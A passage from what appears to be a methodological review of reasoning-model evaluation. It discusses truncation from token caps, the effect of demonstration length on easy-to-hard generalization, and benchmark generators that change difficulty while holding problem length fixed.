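The most basic check is the truncation rate, the share of runs that hit the cap. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends adding it to every evaluation script. In a study of easy-to-hard generalization, researchers should report the rate for each difficulty level, because an average can hide a high rate on hard problems. In the example at the start of this section, the rates are 1% for easy problems and 40% for hard ones, but the average for an equal mix of the two would be about 20%.

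The rates also show how much the missing answers could change accuracy. In that example, accuracy on the hard problems would be 48% if every truncated run had gone on to a wrong answer, and 88% if every one had gone on to a right answer. For easy problems, the range is only 79% to 80%. Because the range for hard problems includes the range for easy ones, the results can't show whether the hard problems were harder for the model.

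A better solution is to raise the cap until accuracy stops changing. In an example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), 3.0% of runs hit a cap of 512 tokens, and accuracy was 92.0%. Doubling the cap to 1,024 tokens reduced truncation to 0.2% of runs and raised accuracy to 93.2%. A higher cap could have raised accuracy by at most another 0.2 percentage points, so 1,024 tokens was enough for that model and task. It might not be enough for another model or for harder problems.

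When a model has a single limit for input and output together, a higher output cap leaves less room for the input, so a long problem may have to be cut. *LongBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark with very long documents, reserved 32,000 tokens for the output of some models because 8,000 would have caused many failures. To make room, it cut the input to 120,000 tokens.

Sometimes a higher cap doesn't help. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's cap from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, and truncation rates hardly changed. A model stuck in a loop would produce this result, and its truncated runs would be failures, not correct solutions that needed slightly more room.

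Dropping truncated runs and scoring only the rest usually makes accuracy look too high, because the runs that finish tend to be on easier problems. In the worked case with caps of 512 and 1,024 tokens, if truncated runs counted as wrong and the other results stayed the same, only about 41% of the runs that finished only under the higher cap were correct (1.14 points of accuracy from 2.8% of runs). About 95% of the runs that finished within 512 tokens were correct, so scoring only those would have given a figure further from the 93.2% at the higher cap than the original 92.0% was.

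The choice can matter much more on other tasks. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) reports that GPT-5 hit its token cap on 3% to 25% of binary additions, depending on the input format. Truncation was most common for medium-length numbers, so in three of the four formats accuracy didn't fall steadily as the numbers grew. Dropping the truncated runs would have raised accuracy at some lengths, by as much as 58 percentage points. Neither way of scoring shows how accurate GPT-5 would have been with more tokens.

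Another option is to compare models only on the problems that all of them finished, as *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* does alongside two other scores. This scores every model on the same problems, but it drops any problem on which even one model hits the cap. The remaining problems are likely to be easier than the original set, so they are a poor basis for measuring the effect of difficulty.

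Truncation doesn't always change which problems count as hard. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) raised a cap from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens, which reduced truncation from 9.6% to 3.2%. Of the problems labelled hard under either cap, 90% were labelled hard under both. The same measure was 88% for two evaluations with the same cap, so raising the cap changed the labels no more than repeating the test did. Lower caps, such as the 300 tokens that Hase and colleagues allowed, could have a larger effect.

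## Training on short demonstrations

Worked solutions to easy problems are usually short, so a model that learns only from them may write too little on hard problems and fail some that it could have solved with more working. Longer demonstrations might prevent this without any labels for hard problems. They worked better than short ones in several studies, but the shortest did slightly better in an experiment that kept the problems and the author of the solutions the same.

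### How short demonstrations could lower SGR

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce demonstrations. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training reduces:

loss = −Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here x is the problem, y_t is token t of the worked solution, and P is the probability the model gives that token after reading everything before it. The sum runs over the whole solution, including the marker that ends it, so the model can learn when to stop as well as what to write. The loss doesn't distinguish a solution that is short because the problem is easy from one that is short because its author writes briefly.

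Suppose a model gets 40% of hard test problems right without training, 60% after training on hard problems, and 50% after training on easy problems with short solutions. SGR is 10/20, or 50%. If researchers give the same easy problems longer solutions and the model then scores 58%, SGR rises to 18/20, or 90%, which means the short solutions caused most of the apparent limit on transfer.

Fine-tuning can stop a model from writing more on harder problems. *m2sv* (2026), a benchmark on relating maps to street-level photographs, reports that Gemini 3 Pro reasoned longer on harder questions, while a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B wrote short reasoning of nearly the same length at every difficulty level. Fine-tuning also raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy, so a fixed length isn't always a handicap. A fixed length probably matters most on hard problems, since *Long or short CoT?* (2025) found that long chains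 of thought helped more on harder tasks.

Short demonstrations may also leave out what to do when a first attempt fails. *Let Me Think!* (2025) describes an experiment in which small models searched for a path through a graph. Some learned from short solutions and others from searches that ran into dead ends and turned back. Both did equally well with a small token budget, but the models that learned from short solutions, which never showed a search continuing after an early failure, stopped improving when the budget grew.

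### Long easy problems against hard ones

In *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether long solutions to easy problems can replace hard problems as training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on sets that they describe as similar in reasoning length but very different in difficulty.

The first comparison used new problems, each combining four facts or methods extracted from existing mathematics problems. The "long" problems have several parts, each meant to be easy, while the "difficult" ones have a single question. The 7B model scored 13.3% on AIME 2024 after training on the long problems and 10% after training on the difficult ones.

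The second comparison used existing problems. Each easy example put two unrelated questions in one prompt, such as how quickly 48 blacksmiths can shoe 60 horses and how many of 25,197,624 hot dogs are left over after packing them in fours. Each hard example was a single problem, such as finding the angle at which a falling ladder starts to slip. The 32B model scored 33.3% on AIME 2024 after either kind of training. The 7B model did better after training on the easy pairs.

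Shen and colleagues conclude that the length of the reasoning matters more than the difficulty of the problem. AIME 2024 is too small to support this on its own. It has 30 problems, so the gap between 13.3% and 10% is one problem. The scores are averages of five trials, so they represent 20 and 15 correct answers, each out of 150 attempts. Even if all the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the difference. For the tie at 33.3%, the standard error is about 5.4 points, so either kind of training could still be up to 10 points better.

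Another weakness of the first comparison is that the "long" problems may have been about as hard as the difficult ones. The instructions for writing the long problems asked for a solution path that isn't obvious and a bottleneck where the solver must "think deeply", and warned against problems that are hard only because they have more steps. The instructions for the difficult problems made almost the same demands, and Shen and colleagues don't report how often people or models solved either set. The pairs give a much clearer contrast in difficulty, although the printed examples also differ in subject (arithmetic versus mechanics).

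Neither comparison included easy problems with short solutions. The results therefore suggest that difficulty made little difference when solutions were about equally long, but they can't show that length raised accuracy.

### Traces of 1,500 to 12,000 tokens

Shen and colleagues tested the effect of length in a separate experiment. They built four training sets of 300 examples each, with solutions of about 1,500, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 tokens, and fine-tuned the 32B model on each set. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 87.6% with the shortest solutions to nearly 93% with the longest, and accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 56.9% to over 63%, or roughly 2 points per doubling of length on each benchmark. Even if each accuracy came from a single trial, the rise on MATH-500 would be nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

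It is less clear that length caused the rise. Shen and colleagues say they grouped problems "of the same difficulty" by solution length, but they give no measure of difficulty for the four groups. The groups contained different problems, and a problem that takes 12,000 tokens to solve is usually harder than one that takes 1,500. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that models used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on the hardest third of competition problems as on the easiest third. Some of the benefit that Shen and colleagues attribute to length could therefore come from harder problems.

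The amount of training text also varied. With 300 examples in every set, the model trained on about 450,000 tokens of short solutions but 3.6 million tokens of long ones. A fairer test would also compare 300 long solutions with 2,400 short ones.

The outputs of the trained models fit the idea of learned brevity only in part:

| Length of training solutions | Average output when correct | Average output when wrong | "But" and "wait" as a share of words when wrong |
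| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,500 tokens | 2,148 tokens | 8,247 tokens | 8.8% |
| 12,000 tokens | 4,716 tokens | 15,695 tokens | 2.1% |

Training on solutions eight times as long roughly doubled the length of the outputs. But when the model trained on short solutions failed, its outputs were more than five times as long as its demonstrations, so stopping too soon probably didn't cause most of these failures. The high share of "but" and "wait" suggests that the model kept switching approaches without making progress. That looks more like the graph experiment, in which models trained on short solutions hadn't learned how to continue after an early failure.

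Shen and colleagues then built a larger set, Long1K, mostly by joining two problems and their solutions into one example. It has 800 such examples, most of them about 32,000 tokens long, and 200 single problems to keep the model from adapting only to pairs. A 32B model trained on Long1K scored 95.6% on MATH-500 and 71.1% on GPQA Diamond. OpenThinker-32B, which was trained on all 114,000 examples in the collection that supplied the pairs, scored 90.6% and 61.6%.

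On AIME 2024, the Long1K model scored lower (50.7%) than LIMO (57.1%) and s1.1 (64.7%), two models trained on up to 1,000 problems chosen partly for their difficulty. On AIME 2025, the Long1K model scored higher, with 53.3% compared with 49.3% for the other two. Each test has only 30 problems, and the models also learned from different demonstrations, so these results don't show whether hard problems add something that length can't replace.

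### When shorter demonstrations win

How well long demonstrations work compared with short ones depends partly on what else changes with their length. *Select2Reason* (2025) sorted a dataset by solution length and trained models on the longest, middle or shortest examples. Models trained on the longest examples did best, and those trained on the shortest did worst, at each of three dataset sizes. But as in the experiment with 300 examples, the problems differed between the groups, so the longest solutions probably belonged to harder problems.

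In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) avoided most of this difficulty by using the same 7,500 MATH training problems for both kinds of demonstration. One teacher model, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote long solutions, and another, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, wrote short ones. The researchers kept only solutions with correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B reached over 70% on MATH-500 after training on the long solutions but stayed below 55% after training on the short ones.

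Increasing the short training data from about 0.25 billion to 1.5 billion tokens added only about 3 points, which didn't close the gap. This is good evidence that long solutions don't help merely by supplying more text. But the two teachers' solutions differ in more than length. The long ones also include multiple approaches, recognition of mistakes and backtracking, and any of these could explain the gain.

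*Don't Overthink it* describes a comparison that kept the teacher fixed as well. QwQ-32B wrote ten solutions to each of 1,000 questions. The researchers made three training sets from the same questions, one with the shortest solution to each, one with the longest, and one with a solution picked at random.

| Model trained | Shortest | Random | Longest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 57.9% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
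| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18.0% | 18.2% | 16.8% |

These are average accuracies on three sets of competition problems. The differences are small, but they don't support the idea that longer demonstrations are better. One reason may be that a model's shorter attempts at a question are more often correct. The shortest of ten attempts therefore tends to be a better solution, and the long set may contain more errors.

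The range of lengths matters too. In the same study, QwQ-32B averaged 8,400 tokens even on the easiest third of the competition problems, so many of the "short" demonstrations were probably longer than the 1,500-token solutions that Shen and colleagues used. Lengthening a demonstration from 1,500 tokens to 6,000 may add checks and alternative approaches that a model needs, while lengthening one from 8,000 to 16,000 may add mostly false starts.

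Small models can also do worse when trained on long demonstrations because they struggle to imitate them. *Concise Reasoning, Big Gains* (2025) compared training on long solutions with training on versions pruned to suit each problem's difficulty. Across 11 benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 43.6% with the pruned solutions and 35.7% with the long ones. The advantage was smaller for a 7-billion-parameter model, which averaged 57.3% with the pruned solutions and 53.3% with the long ones.

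*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) identifies one way this happens. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on long DeepSeek solutions, repetition caused over 60% of its wrong answers. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* reports that small models trained on Sudoku chains of up to 16,384 tokens did badly on puzzles that needed far fewer. Lengthening the demonstrations can thus replace the old failure with a new one.

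Yu and colleagues describe other work in which accuracy rises and then falls as chains of thought get longer. The best length is longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models. Yu and colleagues also warn that many findings about length are only correlational, because longer solutions may also differ in structure, teacher, problem difficulty and the number of tokens they supply.

### Training without fixed demonstrations

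Another way to examine the effect of demonstrations is to train without them. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own solution and a stronger teacher model evaluates every token. The training signal for token t is

A_t = log P_teacher(y_t) − log P_student(y_t)

where both probabilities depend on the problem and on what the student has written so far. A positive signal makes the token more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the student gives a 50% probability to ending its answer at some point, but the teacher gives only 5%. If the student stops there, the signal is log(0.05/0.50), or about −2.3, which discourages stopping. The teacher can correct a habit of brevity in this way without supplying a solution of any particular length.

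Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, used this method to compare training problems at opposite ends of the difficulty range. The easy set came from GSM8K. The hard set came from DeepMath-103K, a collection of mathematics problems rated from 1 to 9, and contained only problems rated above 8. Each set had about 8,000 problems. After training, the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks differed by less than 2 points. Training on either set was generally less effective than training on a more varied mixture, but produced over 80% of the mixture's gain.

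Difficulty also made little difference within a single dataset. Li, Kong and colleagues had the teacher attempt each problem four times, then trained students on problems it always solved, problems it never solved, or a random selection. All three groups of students reached nearly the same accuracy, so the teacher's feedback was useful even on problems it couldn't solve.

If easy problems are worse training data mainly because their demonstrations are short, we would expect this result without those demonstrations. But the experiment doesn't isolate length. The students probably wrote shorter answers to GSM8K problems than to the hardest DeepMath ones, so the training text may still have differed in length. If it did, the result suggests that short solutions are harmless as long as training doesn't push the model to give short answers to every problem.

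Most of the students had also learned from long reasoning before the experiment began, so they could already write long solutions. Easy problems may have been enough to improve that skill, and a model without it might gain much less. The limits of 40,000 to 96,000 tokens were also far higher than those in many fine-tuning experiments.

The teacher matters most for easy-to-hard generalization. It was usually a stronger model that could already solve many of the test problems, and it evaluated every token. People who hope to train a model beyond their own ability have no such teacher. The teacher's origin also mattered. Students trained only on ordinary English problems came close to their teacher on chains of several linked problems when both models came from the same starting model. But one 7-billion-parameter student with a stronger, unrelated teacher gained almost nothing on those chains,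 so removing fixed demonstrations doesn't by itself produce length generalization.

### A four-group experiment

To separate the effects of difficulty and demonstration length, researchers can train four copies of one model. Two learn from easy problems and two from hard ones. Within each pair, one copy gets short solutions and the other gets long solutions to the same problems. All four take the same hard test. Here are some possible results, which extend the earlier SGR example, with the untrained model again at 40%:

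| Training problems | Short demonstrations | Long demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 50% | 58% |
| Hard | 52% | 60% |

The usual comparison, between easy problems with short solutions and hard problems with long ones, shows a gap of 10 points here. In the top row, longer demonstrations of the same problems add 8 points. In either column, hard problems add 2 points at equal demonstration length. SGR is 18/20, or 90%, with long demonstrations and 10/12, or 83%, with short ones.

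The experiment needs the group with hard problems and short solutions to detect whether the effect of length depends on difficulty. If that group scored 44% instead of 52%, longer demonstrations would add 16 points for hard problems but only 8 for easy ones. Hard problems would also be worse training data than easy ones when the solutions were short, perhaps because a brief solution to a hard problem skips steps that the model can't fill in.

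The two long groups should have similar distributions of length, not just similar averages, and so should the two short groups. Each comparison should also be run twice, once with the same number of problems in every group and once with the same number of tokens. In the first version, the long groups train on more tokens. In the second, the short groups need more problems or more passes through the same ones. If long demonstrations have an advantage in both versions, the amount of text can't be the only cause.

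Researchers also need to check how often outputs are truncated in each group. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, a cap of 8,000 tokens would have cut off many outputs from the model trained on 12,000-token solutions.

The test must also be large enough to measure the difference between two groups precisely. At about 50% accuracy, it needs about 2,200 problems for that difference to have a standard error of 1.5 points, if each model is tested once on every problem and the results are independent. Comparing the groups problem by problem can reduce that number, because all groups are tested on the same problems. Training each group several times would show how much the scores vary from run to run.

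### Making a solution longer

Adding text to a solution can easily make it worse. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct solutions and then on altered versions of them. The model averaged 56.7% on four mathematics benchmarks before training and 66.3% after training on the unaltered solutions.

| Change to the demonstrations | Average accuracy after training |
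| --- | --- |
| None | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5% |
| 67% of steps affected by insertions | 52.0% |

Training on demonstrations with inserted steps that broke the logic left the model worse than before training. Wrong final answers did much less harm. Deleting 67% of the steps made the model write nine times as many tokens as before training, yet its accuracy fell. Long outputs are therefore not enough for accuracy if the reasoning is incoherent. This result is also a reason not to make the short demonstrations by cutting steps out of long ones.

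Building long solutions from a fixed set of actions works better than random insertion, but the results can still be worse training data than long solutions a model writes in its usual way. Yeo and colleagues prompted models to clarify a problem, break it down, solve a step, reflect and answer, then joined the outputs into long solutions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 48.2% on MATH-500 after training on these, compared with 54.1% after training on ordinary long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview. The difference was larger on a sample of MMLU-Pro, where the scores were 18.1% and 32.0%.

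Joining separate problems, as in Long1K, adds length without filler. Each solution stays as short as before, though, so the model practises writing more but not reasoning for longer. If the problems were linked, with each answer supplying a number for the next question, the model would have to carry results forward. Linked problems would also lengthen the problem statement and might be harder, so they would need their own short-demonstration group.

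For the four-group experiment, the safest method is probably to have one teacher write many solutions to each problem, then discard the incorrect ones and keep one short and one long solution. This keeps the problem and teacher the same across both lengths, and it removes much of the quality difference that may have favoured short solutions in *Don't Overthink it*. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a related method, CoT-Valve, which builds solutions of a range of lengths for the same question.

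Some easy problems may have no useful long solution. A simple sum needs only one line, and a model that writes 5,000 tokens on it is probably repeating itself. To get longer demonstrations, researchers can choose easy problems with many routine steps, write out calculations that the original solution skipped, or add a check by a second method. People can verify this extra work because the problems are easy, but they need to check the steps as well as the answer, since a solution can contain a mistake and still end correctly.

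## Building problems whose difficulty changes while length stays fixed

Researchers who generate their own problems can change the difficulty without changing the length. For example, 123456 + 321432 = 444888 needs no carrying, while 587694 + 346587 = 934281 needs five carries. Both problems add two six-digit numbers and have a six-digit answer. If a model gets the first kind right more often, the length of the statement or the answer can't be the reason.

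Even when two sums are the same length, the length of the working could explain a difference in accuracy. A model that writes out each column does six single-digit additions for a six-digit sum with no carries, but eleven for one with five carries, because it also has to add the carries. If it gets each addition right 98% of the time, it solves the first kind of sum 89% of the time and the second 80%, even though no single addition is harder. Requiring the same format for every column can prevent this. For example, each line could look like "6 + 2 + 0 = 08", where the third number is the carry from the previous column. Both sums then take six lines of equal length.

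Columns with a carry also have larger digits, because two digits must be fairly large to produce one. The digits average about 6 in these columns and 3 in columns without a carry. If a model is worse at 9 + 8 than at 2 + 3, some of the apparent effect of carrying comes from the size of the digits. Testing the model on single columns would show how much.

Repeating the digits makes each problem longer without making any column harder:

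| | No carries | Five carries in every six columns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 digits | 123456 + 321432 = 444888 | 587694 + 346587 = 934281 |
| 12 digits | 123456123456 + 321432321432 = 444888444888 | 587694587694 + 346587346587 = 934281934281 |

Comparing problems within a row shows the effect of carrying at a fixed length, and comparing them within a column shows the effect of length. Random sampling would rarely produce these problems (only about 2% of random pairs of six-digit numbers need no carries), so the generator should choose the digits one place at a time.

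### How CogniLoad builds its puzzles

*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to logic puzzles. Each puzzle starts by describing several people. Brent, for example, is wearing green socks and purple gloves and last listened to classical music. A list of statements, applied in order, then changes these facts. One statement, "The people wearing green socks listen to electronic music", changes what Brent last listened to. At the end, the model has to give one fact about one person, such as the colour of Brent's socks.

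The generator has three settings. N is the number of statements (20, 50, 100 or 250). The intrinsic difficulty d, from 1 to 10, sets the number of people, the number of attributes each person has, and the largest number of conditions and changes in a statement. The third setting, ρ, is the percentage of statements that change the person in the final question. The other statements change only other people, but their wording is similar, so the model can't easily ignore them.

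To write a statement, the generator first sets whether the statement should affect the person in the question, then picks a person for it to apply to. It draws the number of conditions and the number of changes at random, each between 1 and d. The conditions describe the chosen person's current attributes, so the statement applies to at least that person. The generator rejects any statement that would break the puzzle, such as a supposedly irrelevant one that would change the person in the question.

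Kaiser and colleagues tested 22 models on 140 combinations of the settings, with 100 puzzles per combination for 13 of the models and 10 for the others. These are some of the results:

| Model | N = 20 | N = 100 | N = 250 | d = 1 | d = 5 | d = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 96% | 76% | 100% | 94% | 82% |
| o3 | 99% | 94% | 68% | 96% | 90% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 82% | 21% | 95% | 72% | 65% |
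| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 89% | 48% | 27% | 82% | 54% | 36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 38% | 26% | 76% | 48% | 28% |

Each figure is an average over the other two settings. To estimate the effects together, Kaiser and colleagues fitted this regression to each model's results:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = β₀ + β_d·d + β_N·log₁₀(N) + β_ρ·ρ + β_ρ²·ρ²

The squared term is there because many models did worst when 25% to 50% of the statements were relevant. For GPT-5, β_d is −0.39 and β_N is −5.11. If GPT-5 has a 90% chance of solving a puzzle, doubling the number of statements reduces the chance to 66%, while raising d by one reduces it to 86%.

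Both coefficients were negative and statistically significant for every model. Whether length is the dominant constraint, as Kaiser and colleagues call it, depends on the model and the range of settings. Going from 20 to 250 statements raises log₁₀(N) by about 1.1, while d varies by 9 from its lowest value to its highest. Multiplying these changes by the coefficients gives a larger effect for d than for N in nine of the 22 models, mostly weaker ones.

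### More text at higher difficulty

Fixing N holds the number of statements constant, but each statement still gets longer as d rises. A statement has on average (d + 1)/2 conditions and the same number of changes, for a total of d + 1 clauses. The opening description also grows, from two facts at d = 1 (two people with one attribute each) to 100 facts at d = 10. A puzzle with 100 statements therefore has about 200 clauses at the lowest difficulty and 1,200 at the highest. The drop in accuracy as d rises reflects both harder tracking and about six times as much text.

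The published puzzles allow a fairer comparison. A puzzle with d = 5 and 50 statements has about 325 clauses, and one with d = 10 and 20 statements has about 320, so the amount of text is nearly equal, although the harder puzzle has fewer steps. Comparing these two groups would show whether the extra people and attributes add more difficulty than the shorter sequence removes.

Changing ρ leaves the amount of text almost the same, since relevant and irrelevant statements have the same average number of clauses. But ρ isn't a simple measure of difficulty, because raising it adds changes to track and removes distractions. This may be why accuracy often falls and then rises again as ρ increases.

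### Truncation in CogniLoad

The puzzle and the model's output together could use at most about 32,000 tokens. Longer puzzles required more output but left less room for it. For 350 puzzles with 250 statements each, Kaiser and colleagues counted 268 context-limit failures for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 32 for GPT-5 and 24 for o3. This category also includes empty outputs, so the token limit may not have caused every failure.

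Gemini gave a wrong answer to only 10 of these puzzles. It was right on 88% of those it finished, compared with 84% for GPT-5, although its overall accuracy was 21% and GPT-5's was 76%. The puzzles Gemini finished were probably easier than average, so the comparison doesn't show that it reasons better. But its decline with length, the steepest of the 22 models in the regression, comes mostly from the cap.

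The cap also accounts for most of the apparent effect of difficulty on Gemini. Its accuracy fell from 95% at d = 1 to 65% at d = 10. Out of 280 puzzles at each difficulty, context-limit failures rose from 10 to 88, while wrong answers rose only from 5 to 9. Among the puzzles it finished, accuracy fell from 98% to 95%.

Truncation can't explain the results for Qwen3-32B. In 3,500 attempts at the longest puzzles, it hit the context limit once and gave 2,541 wrong answers in the expected format. It almost never hit the limit at any level of d, but its wrong answers in that format rose from 626 to 1,994 out of 2,800. These errors suggest that it lost track of the changes. The same benchmark can therefore measure mostly the token cap for one model and reasoning errors for another.

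### Measuring the work a puzzle requires

A follow-up study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026), tested 25 models on CogniLoad and reported completion separately from correctness. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 77% of the puzzles and got 97% of those right. GPT-5 finished 98% and got 95% right, while Qwen3-32B finished nearly all but got only half right.

The follow-up also gives a formula for the work each puzzle requires:

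W = Σ k_t (over all statements) + Σ m_t (over relevant statements)

Here k_t is the number of conditions in statement t and m_t is the number of changes. A solver who tracks only the person in the question must check every statement's conditions but apply its changes only if the statement affects that person. A statement with two conditions and three changes therefore counts as five units if it affects that person and two if it doesn't.

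For 100 statements, half of them relevant, the average is 150 units at d = 1 and 825 at d = 10, so the required output grows with difficulty as well as with text length. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 53 tokens per unit on average and GPT-5 wrote 24. At those rates, 825 units would take Gemini about 44,000 tokens, which is over the cap, and GPT-5 about 20,000. Both estimates are probably too high because the models wrote less per unit on larger puzzles, but they show why the cap affected Gemini more.

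As puzzles grew from 20 to 250 statements, correct answers per 1,000 generated tokens fell by roughly 70% to 90% for most models. This drop doesn't show that length made their reasoning worse, because a puzzle with 250 statements requires 12.5 times as much work as one with 20. If accuracy stayed the same and output grew in proportion to the work, this measure would fall by 92%.

The study's results also support matching problems by the output length they require rather than the length models actually write. Among finished puzzles, wrong answers used 1.23 times as many tokens as right ones on average, and 1.86 times as many for GPT-5. Matching by actual length would therefore partly match problems by whether the model answered correctly.

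The results still don't show whether length reduces accuracy more on harder problems, as some of the padding experiments suggested. The regression in *CogniLoad* has no term for an interaction between d and N, and Kaiser and colleagues leave that question to future work. Data from the 13 models tested on 100 puzzles per combination could help answer it, because each of those models has 700 puzzles for each pairing of d and N. At about 50% accuracy, the standard error for an interaction estimated from two difficulties and two lengths would be under 4 percentage points, compared with about 12 for the models tested on 10 puzzles per combination.

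### Word problems with adjustable noise

In *GSM-Infinite*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a generator for arithmetic word problems like those in GSM8K. They wanted one partly because GSM8K has too few hard problems. Only 26 problems in its test set need exactly eight operations.

The generator starts with a graph in which each node is a quantity and the links show how to calculate one quantity from others. If tomatoes cost $1 and eggs cost twice as much, a link runs from the price of tomatoes to the price of eggs. Difficulty is the smallest number of operations needed to reach the answer. The generator lengthens the text by adding quantities that depend on the original ones but don't affect the answer. For example, a question about the price of eggs might also say that cheese costs three times as much as eggs.

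Adding irrelevant text can bring problems with different numbers of operations to about the same length, such as 8,000 or 16,000 tokens. But problems with more operations then contain less irrelevant text. If each operation takes 50 tokens to describe, an 8,000-token problem with 10 operations has 7,500 tokens of irrelevant text, while one with 100 operations has only 3,000. The additional distracting text in the easier problem could hide part of the effect of difficulty.

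Accuracy fell along S-shaped or exponential curves as the number of operations rose. With the number of operations held fixed, models also did worse on longer texts. But more operations require longer solutions, and a constant error rate per step would alone produce an exponential decline. These results don't show that the individual steps became harder.

The generator can also pose problems in forward or reverse mode, which changes difficulty with less effect on length. A forward problem might give the numbers of lions and monkeys and ask for the total. The reverse version gives the total and the number of lions and asks for the number of monkeys. Both versions have two known quantities and one operation, but Zhou, Liu and colleagues found that models consistently did better on forward problems. Reversing more complicated problems can produce quadratic equations, so researchers would still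 need to check that the solutions are equally long.

### Strings of equal length with different rules

Formal languages are sets of strings that follow exact rules, and they provide another way to change difficulty at a fixed length. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks them by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognize them. These three strings all have 12 letters:

| String | Rule | Memory needed |
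| --- | --- | --- |
| abababababab | Repeat "ab" | A fixed amount |
| aaaaaabbbbbb | As many b's as a's, after the a's | A stack that grows with the string |
| aaaabbbbcccc | Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, in that order | More than a single stack |

In *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used the Chomsky hierarchy to build ChomskyBench, a set of 115 tasks. Many ask the model to simulate a machine step by step, and a separate setting controls the length or depth of the input. Because more complex languages often need longer strings, they made the length ranges overlap across levels. They report that accuracy falls more between levels of the hierarchy than with length within a level, but they give no figures when discussing this comparison.

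The published accuracies don't fall steadily as the language class becomes more complex. GPT-5 solved 25% of tasks in the simplest class (regular languages), 7% in the next (deterministic context-free languages), and 22% in the most complex. With only 15 to 29 tasks per class, one task can change a score by 3 to 7 points. The results are weak evidence that language class affects accuracy independently of length.

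The amount of work also differs between tasks with equally long inputs. One of the paper's examples is a machine that recognizes palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. Comparing the outermost letters and working inwards means crossing the string repeatedly, which takes about 90 moves for 12 letters, compared with 12 moves for a machine that reads the string once. o3 took an average of 21 seconds on regular-language tasks and 77 seconds on context-sensitive ones, the class that includes the third string in the table. These times suggest that the solutions were not equally long, though time is only a rough guide to output length.

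### What each generator leaves uncontrolled

Some generators don't try to separate length from difficulty. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) uses the length of arithmetic expressions as its measure of difficulty. This suits its study of training, but it makes the effects of length and difficulty impossible to separate. *SPARK* (2026) describes 4,500 generated problems, each with a recorded token count and difficulty score, so a researcher could select easy and hard problems of equal length. But there may be few good matches, because the difficulty scores rise with factors such as longer chains of rules and larger graphs, which usually take more text to describe.

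| Generator | Difficulty setting | Length setting | What still changes with difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | Number of carries | Number of digits | Size of the digits, and working unless the format is fixed |
| CogniLoad | People, attributes and clauses (d) | Number of statements | Statement length and required output |
| GSM-Infinite | Number of operations | Amount of irrelevant text | Proportion of irrelevant text and required output |
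| ChomskyBench | Class of language | Length or depth of the input | Required output |

None of these generators pads problems with neutral text to give them exactly the same number of tokens. Padding would keep the statement length constant, but irrelevant text can lower accuracy, and easy problems would usually need more of it than hard ones. Changing a problem's structure without adding text, as in the carry example, is safer.

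### A procedure for length-fixed problems

The first step is to choose a difficulty setting that changes how the parts of a problem relate to each other without changing the number of parts. One such setting is reasoning depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. The two problems below have the same number of letters, digits and additions. The model gives only the last digit of each result, so larger totals don't make the answer longer.

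| | Depth 1 | Depth 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statement | A = 3, B = A + 2, C = A + 4, D = A + 1, E = A + 5 | A = 3, B = A + 2, C = B + 4, D = C + 1, E = D + 5 |
| Answer | B = 5, C = 7, D = 4, E = 8 | B = 5, C = 9, D = 0, E = 5 |

The next step is to make the easy and hard problem statements the same length in tokens. Models split text into tokens differently, so researchers should count tokens for every model they test. If the lengths still differ, they can add neutral text, but they should also test the easy version with and without it. If a model's accuracy changes, the added text isn't neutral for that model.

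The question then determines how much output the problem requires. If it asks only for E, the first problem needs one addition and the second needs four. At 98% accuracy per addition, the model would get them right 98% and 92% of the time, a gap that comes only from the number of steps. If it asks for all four results and all must be right, both problems need four additions and the expected accuracy on each is 92%. A lower score on the deeper problem would then suggest that steps are harder when they depend on earlier results. When the required output can't be equal, researchers can measure it with a formula like the one for CogniLoad and compare problems with similar values.

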